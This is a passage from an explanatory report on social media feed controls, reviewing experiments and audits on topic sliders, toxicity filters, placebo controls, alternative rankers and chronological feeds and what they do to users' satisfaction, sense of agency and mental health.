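The newer tools have been scrutinized much less. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent audit of TikTok's topic sliders or of the typed requests that Instagram, Threads, Facebook and YouTube now accept. When Instagram extended its topic controls, Social Media Today said it would be interesting to see how many people used such tools and what their cumulative effect was, but that information is still missing.

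Cloned accounts would work well for testing these controls. A researcher could give two TikTok accounts the same history, turn down the slider for current affairs on one, and count how many current affairs videos each account gets over the next few hundred videos. The slider for AI-generated videos, which TikTok announced in November 2025, would be harder to test. It lets people reduce such videos but not remove them, according to TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025), so finding a few in the feed wouldn't show that the slider had failed. The slider also depends on TikTok recognising the videos, and eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* points out that creators forget to label them and that labels can disappear when someone uploads a copy. An auditor who counted only labelled videos could find a large drop even if unlabelled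 ones kept appearing.

### News readers who could edit their profiles

The closest evidence on profile-editing tools such as Instagram's comes from an experiment with a purpose-built news recommender, reported in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024). The 146 participants were American voters recruited online in late 2021. The researchers excluded 44 for failing attention checks, which left 102.

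The recommender chose from political articles whose sources had ratings from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Participants answered questions about their politics and then voted up or down on 30 articles, which took about an hour. Half of them could also see the system's description of them, which showed a political position and a level of interest for each of 11 topics, such as guns and taxes. They could change any of these with a slider. The page with the sliders appeared automatically after every five articles.

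The system scored each article with a version of the formula for requests described earlier:

Score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the profile

Dividing both weights by 0.4 makes this the same as giving the match a w of 1.5. In the earlier example, a w of 0.125 was enough to give the bread lesson the same score as the quarrel. The effects would presumably be smaller on a platform that gave its users' edits less weight.

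Liu, Shivaram and colleagues compared the top 200 articles in each person's ranking before and after the session. They measured extremeness as the average distance of the ratings from zero. Among people whose rankings started out moderately or highly extreme, the rankings of those with sliders became less extreme by 0.43 and 0.40 points respectively, while the rankings of those who could only vote hardly changed. Among people who started with the mildest articles, rankings became 0.15 points more extreme for those with sliders and 0.12 points less extreme for those who could only vote.

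The sliders let people move in whichever direction they wanted, but did not broaden what the system offered them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of political positions fell by 0.17 with the sliders and by 0.16 without them. A ranking can become milder and narrower at the same time. For example, an even mixture of all five ratings has an extremeness of 1.2 and the highest possible diversity, while a list of only −1 articles has an extremeness of 1 and no diversity. The sliders did seem to slow the narrowing for people whose rankings began with a middling range of views.

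These results are tentative. Each subgroup had about 34 people, split between the two conditions. The researchers also report a stricter threshold to account for testing four measures. None of the differences between the conditions meets it, though the loss of diversity within each group does. People may also use a new tool differently in the first hour than they would over a year.

Both groups tended to agree that they had seen politically diverse articles, but agreement in the voting-only group dropped substantially when the researchers showed them a chart of what they had actually received. If people misjudge the variety of 30 articles they have just read, they probably can't judge reliably whether a button has changed a feed of thousands of videos.

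### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer some choice over ranking and requires the largest ones to undergo an outside audit every year. The platforms choose and pay the auditors. Unlike academics using scripted accounts, the auditors can inspect code and question staff, so their reports ought to be the best evidence available.

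Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four reports from the first round, which appeared in late 2024 and covered the period from August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok. All four reports dealt with the same duty to let users change how the platform ranks content for them, but the auditors checked it in different ways:

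- On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an influence. It did not say how large the influence was.
- On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the options were available and easy to reach. The two reports are nearly identical.
- On TikTok, KPMG tried to establish whether the options had altered the recommendations throughout the whole period. It admitted that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made".

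Auditors gave TikTok a negative conclusion and passed the other platforms. Solarova and colleagues note that the auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave the worst result, while others reached confident conclusions about systems that were just as hard to assess. The verdicts may differ more because of the auditors' methods than because of the platforms, though this doesn't show that TikTok's options worked or that YouTube's didn't.

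EY's findings on Meta's apps seem to conflict with the Dutch ruling that the unprofiled feeds were too hard to reach, although the interface may have changed between the two. An auditor who checks only once that an option exists won't notice if the setting resets when the user reopens the app, as Meta's did.

Relying on a platform's own account of its system is risky too. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

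The public reports leave out confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more than Solarova and colleagues could see. The researchers want auditors to add scripted accounts that use a platform for weeks and record whether a chosen option keeps its effect as the system retrains. They concede that such audits are hard to build, the scripted users are still too simple, and the results often fail to replicate. Conventional auditors would still have to check what scripts can't observe, such as a company's security practices.

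## Whether feed controls make people better off

A feed control can work as promised without making its user happier. Suppose a late-night viewer asks to see fewer arguments and the platform shows fewer. They may like the app more and feel more in control of it, but go to bed just as late and be just as anxious the following week.

### What the experiments measure and what they change

Satisfaction is how people judge the feed or the platform, usually in a rating they give straight after using it. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their results. Mood is how someone feels at the time, and it can change within minutes. Mental health changes more slowly, and researchers usually measure it by asking about symptoms such as worry or poor sleep over the past two weeks. One of these can improve while another gets worse. In Milli and colleagues' audit, for example,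 Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks even though those picks made them angrier.

Some experiments offer people a control over their feed and compare them with people who have none. Others alter the feed without asking users, or replace personalised ranking with newest-first order. Only the first kind directly tests whether having control makes people better off. Even if hiding hostile posts makes randomly chosen people unhappy, people who ask for the same filter might benefit because they want it and know what it does.

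### Offering people a control

*Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of merely offering users a filter. Respondents rated posts from a fictional platform, and half had the option to filter out toxic political content. Everyone rated identical posts, so any difference between the groups came from the offer or the choice, not from the content.

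People who had the option to use a filter were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose to use it rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who never had the option. The hostility result is weaker, because people who want a filter may be more sensitive to hostility in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

Alqabandi and colleagues think the choice raised people's expectations. Someone who asks for a feed without toxic posts may judge the posts they see by a stricter standard. They may also give harsh ratings to "train" the algorithm, just as music listeners in Cen and colleagues' experiment changed their ratings when they thought the ratings mattered. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive content rated it as more hostile than people who saw a mix of positive and negative content. Perhaps a slightly sharp remark stands out more when nothing worse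 surrounds it. A platform that evaluated its filter by asking users how hostile their feeds were could therefore wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

*The Illusion of Control*, published in 2018, reported a placebo effect in which viewers were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Viewers often blamed themselves when the results were not what they expected. Given this effect, a platform could cheaply raise its ratings by adding a fake slider.

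The placebo effect of feed controls now looks much smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered the feed by popularity, and others had an identical slider that showed a random selection of posts. The rest had no slider, and either saw posts in newest-first or random order or had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

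In the 2018 study, a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, and Hsu and colleagues estimated a 96% chance that it was below 0.45 points. They suspect that the earlier slider was not a pure placebo. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled them let people see more posts. In the new experiment, anyone could see more by scrolling.

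About 30% of people with a slider used it, and they seemed slightly more satisfied. People who left their slider alone were no more satisfied than people without one. Using the placebo raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Neither the swap button nor the random order helped. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people who expect a control to improve their feed see the feed more favourably. They did not measure those expectations, because asking people what they expect can change it.

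The working slider did barely better than the fake one. This result is discouraging, but the test was limited. Few people strongly want a popularity slider, and a minute is too short for most controls to matter. In the main experiment, participants also browsed posts on topics they had just picked rather than their own feeds. A smaller follow-up with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds again found little difference. *The Illusion of Control* had also found that the controls people already used on social media had little effect on satisfaction.

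Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, measured users' sense of agency. Twenty people aged 21 to 28 used their own TikTok accounts on a tablet in a laboratory and tried four versions of the feed in varying order. One was the ordinary feed, and in another, users had to tap each video to play it. A third stopped after a fixed number of videos until the user chose to load more. The last combined both changes, and none of the versions altered the ranking.

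The average score on a questionnaire about agency rose from 4.56 with the ordinary feed to 5.25 with tap-to-play. The version that stopped between batches scored 4.75, which was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary feed. Participants overestimated the length of 4- to 12-minute sessions by an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary feed and 200 seconds with tap-to-play, but their estimates varied so widely that this difference is only suggestive.

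Yet participants generally preferred the version that stopped between batches. One explained that they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along" and would find constant tapping frustrating. A company that asked users which design they liked would therefore pick the one that gave them less sense of agency. That may be the right choice, since people sometimes want to give up control for half an hour. The study had only twenty participants, all of whom could see which version they were using, so it can't show how most people would react.

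### A trial of teaching people to curate

*Curating your Feed* (Gauthier et al., 2026), a trial registered in July 2026, comes closest to testing whether control improves well-being in ordinary use. The researchers planned to recruit between 1,000 and 5,000 active Instagram users aged 18 to 35 in the United States. Participants would first answer a survey and share data on what Instagram shows them. The researchers would then teach a random half to use two of the app's built-in curation tools and encourage them to do so. About six weeks later, everyone would answer the survey and share their data again.

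The survey covers people's experience of Instagram, their well-being and mental health, their political attitudes and their views on gender. It also asks whether they know about the tools, use them and find them useful. Because the researchers collect feed data both times, they can check whether the lesson changed what people saw. They planned to finish teaching by the end of September 2026, so the last follow-up surveys would fall in mid-November. The registry lists no results, and the trial's official end date is 31 December 2027.

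Even a well-run trial of this kind could miss a real benefit. Some people will ignore the lesson, and some in the other half will find the tools by themselves. Suppose the lesson leads an extra 30% of people to use the tools. If the tools improve well-being by 0.10 standard deviations for those people, the average difference between the two halves is only 0.03. With 2,500 people in each half, a standard calculation suggests that the trial could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.08, or somewhat smaller after adjusting for people's earlier answers. To produce a difference of 0.08, the tools would have to improve those people's well-being by about 0.27, which is a large effect to expect from feed settings.

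A positive result would also need careful interpretation, because the lesson itself might make people feel more in control, just as the offer of a filter seems to have made Alqabandi and colleagues' respondents more satisfied. If well-being improved but the feeds hardly changed, the lesson would be a more likely cause than the feeds.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, changed people's feeds without giving them any control. Participants installed a browser extension, knowing only that it was part of a paid study on improving their social media experience. For a randomly chosen 60% of them, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. It hid any item that a classifier estimated more than a third of human readers would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people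 out of a discussion. For half of this group, it also hid posts that treated opponents as inferior or less than human.

The filter removed almost all toxic posts on the devices it covered. These posts made up 7.75% of what the comparison group saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw. After six weeks, the filtered group's combined index of anxiety and depression symptoms was 0.15 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the filter, enough to move a person from the median to about the 56th percentile. The increase was 0.7 points out of 21 on the anxiety questionnaire and 1 point out of 27 on the depression questionnaire.

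The share of people above the cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one questionnaire rose by 12.1 percentage points. This sounds more alarming than the average change but is probably less reliable. About 31% of participants were above a cutoff at the start. If scores followed a bell curve, an average shift of 0.15 standard deviations would move only about another 5% or 6% of participants above one. Crossing a cutoff is also only a reason to assess someone further, rather than a diagnosis.

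Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had half of the comparison group use an extension that hid a similar amount of content at random. These users' symptoms did not get worse, so the disruption of losing posts is unlikely to explain why the filtered group's did. The filtered group was no more likely than the others to report that their social media experience had changed. Results were similar during the 2024 US election campaign and outside it.

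Filtering hostile exchanges out of people's feeds may have made them lonelier. The filtered group's loneliness score rose by 0.34 standard deviations. One possible explanation is that even a hostile exchange shows that other people are there and care about the same things, so a feed without such exchanges may feel emptier. This is the largest effect in the study, but it rests on less data because only participants in the second of two waves answered the loneliness questions both before and six weeks after the change. Adding the first wave's later answers reduces the estimate to 0.21.

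The pattern of harm fits the loneliness explanation. Symptoms rose by about 0.17 among people who mostly used Facebook and 0.21 among those who mostly used X, but by only 0.01 among Reddit users, who tend to follow topics more than friends. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from public figures, and for Democrats and Republicans than for independents. Most toxic political posts that clearly took a side took the reader's own. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts took the reader's side, 11% took the other side, and the rest were unclear. So the filter removed a good deal of anger expressed by readers' political allies. These comparisons between groups are not randomised, so they support the loneliness explanation without proving it.

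Another suggestion is that rude strangers make people feel better about themselves. The filtered group rated their own good qualities less favourably relative to other people's, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

The finding is surprising enough to need replication. Its margin of error runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.25, so any real effect may be fairly small. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compare it with experiments by Allcott and colleagues in which people quit Facebook before an election. Quitting for four weeks in 2018 improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and quitting in 2020 improved a similar measure by about 0.06. It would be odd, though not impossible, for removing one post in thirteen to harm people more than quitting Facebook helped them. People who quit also escape other things that may lower their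 mood, such as envy of their friends' lives, and have more time for other activities.

### Five rankers meant to improve the feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. The project shared some researchers and software with the toxicity experiment, and again participants could not choose how their feeds were changed. Two rankers moved posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning towards the top, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

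Stray and colleagues asked people whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The combined user experience score fell by an average of 0.038 standard deviations across the five rankers. The news ranker (−0.068) and the stereotype ranker (−0.064) accounted for most of the decline. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experience.

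Stray and colleagues don't know why the two rankers did worse. News is often upsetting, and people may dislike posts that contradict their assumptions. The stereotype ranker also replaced posts with content from accounts users did not follow, which may have removed something they valued. Researchers and expert judges had selected these rankers because they seemed likely to do good, but users on average had a slightly worse time. The rankers did achieve some of what their designers wanted, since hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, so a ranking can be better for society without being better for its users.

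The rankers had no detectable effect on general well-being, which the researchers measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. They also did not change the answers to an in-feed question about whether reading the platform that day made people angry, sad or disgusted. Few people answered that question, so the study could have missed a modest change in mood.

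Time spent on the platforms also changed very little, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 on X. If people had simply spent less time on feeds they enjoyed less, time on X should have fallen too.

These results contradict the toxicity experiment less directly than they seem to. A ranker that moves a hostile post down leaves it in the feed for anyone who scrolls far enough, while the toxicity filter removed it. The questions about feeling cheerful and rested are also less specific than the ones about symptoms. If loneliness was the problem, a ranker may have avoided it by keeping friends' arguments in the feed.

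Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of a test of two algorithms on Bluesky before and after the 2024 election. The engagement-based algorithm amplified emotional and moralising posts, and the article presents the alternative as a way to make feeds less hostile and more enjoyable. However, enjoyment is a form of satisfaction and is only weak evidence about mental health.

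### Turning personalised ranking off

Critics of engagement ranking often recommend going back to newest-first feeds. Researchers working with Meta tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and published the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Consenting users who moved to a newest-first feed were less active and spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content.

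People may use a feed less because it no longer hooks them or because it has become dull. The changes in content don't show whether people are better off, because they include both more untrustworthy posts and fewer insults.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing the switch between the For You and newest-first feeds in both directions. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in summer 2023 and paid them to stay on their assigned feed. The main sample had 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% of them used For You, the default, and 24% had switched to newest-first.

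Among people who had been using newest-first, moving to For You raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of them used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on newest-first. Moving from For You to newest-first reduced engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant. Neither change significantly affected well-being, as measured by survey questions about life satisfaction.

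The 24% had actively chosen the newest-first feed, and the experiment moved half of them to the algorithmic one. Those who were moved used X more and were not measurably less happy with their lives. Their extra use is as ambiguous as the reduced use in the Meta study. A platform could cite these results as proof that they preferred the algorithm, even though they had indicated otherwise by choosing newest-first.

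The best-known findings from Gauthier and colleagues' study are political. Moving to For You shifted people's opinions on current issues in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but leaving For You did not shift them back. The study found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see in a newest-first feed. This supports the earlier doubt that newest-first order is a clean alternative to algorithmic ranking. The Meta study, which only tested turning the algorithm off, likewise found that doing so had no political effect.

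### How much weight the results can bear

The table shows the experiments that measured mental health or well-being over several weeks. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Main sample | Time before final survey | Effect on mental health or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | 664 | 6 weeks | Worse by 0.15 |
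| Stray and colleagues | One of five new rankers | 9,386 | 3 to 4 months | No significant effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | From newest-first to For You | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Worse by 0.03, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | From For You to newest-first | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Worse by 0.01, not significant |

None of these experiments found that changing the feed improved people's mental health. The two results for X are fairly precise. Calculations from the published statistics indicate that the effect of leaving For You on well-being was probably between an improvement of 0.03 and a decline of 0.05. So turning off X's ranking seems to do less good than quitting Facebook did, though the platforms and questions differ. Joining For You could have lowered well-being by as much as 0.10, but that estimate is less certain because fewer people were in the comparison.

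An experiment of six or seven weeks is long enough for symptoms to change but may be too short for people's habits or friendships to adjust. In the toxicity experiment, the estimated harm was 0.17 at six weeks and 0.13 at twelve, though the later estimate was less certain. This is some evidence that the harm didn't fade quickly.

Many participants dropped out, especially in the studies that required people to install software. The toxicity experiment enrolled 1,394 people and analysed 664. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386, and only 53% completed a survey after the new rankers had started. In both projects, people dropped out at about the same rate whether or not their feeds had changed. This is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. On X, people assigned to switch feeds were slightly more likely to leave (22.7% compared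 with 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest this did not produce the main results.

Self-selection is the most serious problem in applying these experiments to user control. They estimate the average effect of a change, but a feed control affects those who choose it. Suppose a fifth of users would choose a toxicity filter and improve by 0.10, while everyone else would get worse by about 0.21 if it were imposed on them. Imposing it on all users would still worsen the average by about 0.15. The people most upset by hostile posts are the most likely to want a filter, and they might be the ones it helps. But it might instead harm them, because the estimated harm was largest among people who already had the most symptoms, though that difference may be due to chance.

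Researchers could test whether a content filter makes people better off by asking everyone whether they want it, then randomly giving it to half of those who say yes and half of those who say no. How they asked would matter, because the design of the question may affect what people pick and therefore who ends up in the group that wanted the filter. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people signing up for a new platform had to choose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content".

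### Choosing what does not help

People might choose a control that makes them feel worse because its effects are hard to predict and hard to notice. Someone deciding whether to hide hostile posts can easily imagine the insults they would avoid, but less easily imagine missing the company of people who are angry about the same things. Once they change the setting, they can feel satisfied with it within a minute, while a one-point rise on a 27-point depression scale takes weeks and could have many other causes. Participants in the toxicity experiment did not notice that their feeds had changed, so they could hardly have traced a few bad nights to the filter.

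People also want things from a feed besides feeling well. A person may follow news of a war because they think they should, and accept that it will upset them. The TikTok user who wanted to be carried along knew what they were giving up. In interviews for Ofcom's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content*, participants said they enjoyed the unpredictability of new content but felt they had too little control over whether it would upset them. They thought filters could protect their well-being, and some imagined using one only for a while. No single setting can satisfy all these wishes, because they conflict.

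The evidence on well-being therefore can't settle whether people should have the choice. People don't have to prove that a newspaper improves their mental health before subscribing to it. Removing a control would leave them with the platform's default ranking, which no experiment here shows to be better for them. An average effect is an especially poor reason to overrule someone's choice, because people know things about themselves that no survey measured.

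Users' freedom to choose a filter doesn't entitle a company to market it as good for mental health. If the toxicity result holds up, users should know about it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest a gentler design, in which the platform labels toxic posts and lets each user decide whether to open them. Users would still see signs of other people in their feeds, and each decision would be small enough to reverse, but nobody has yet tested whether this design avoids the harm.

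Placebo controls are also objectionable under the argument from choice, even if they leave people satisfied. A user who moves a slider that does nothing has not decided anything about their feed, and may stop looking for a control that works.
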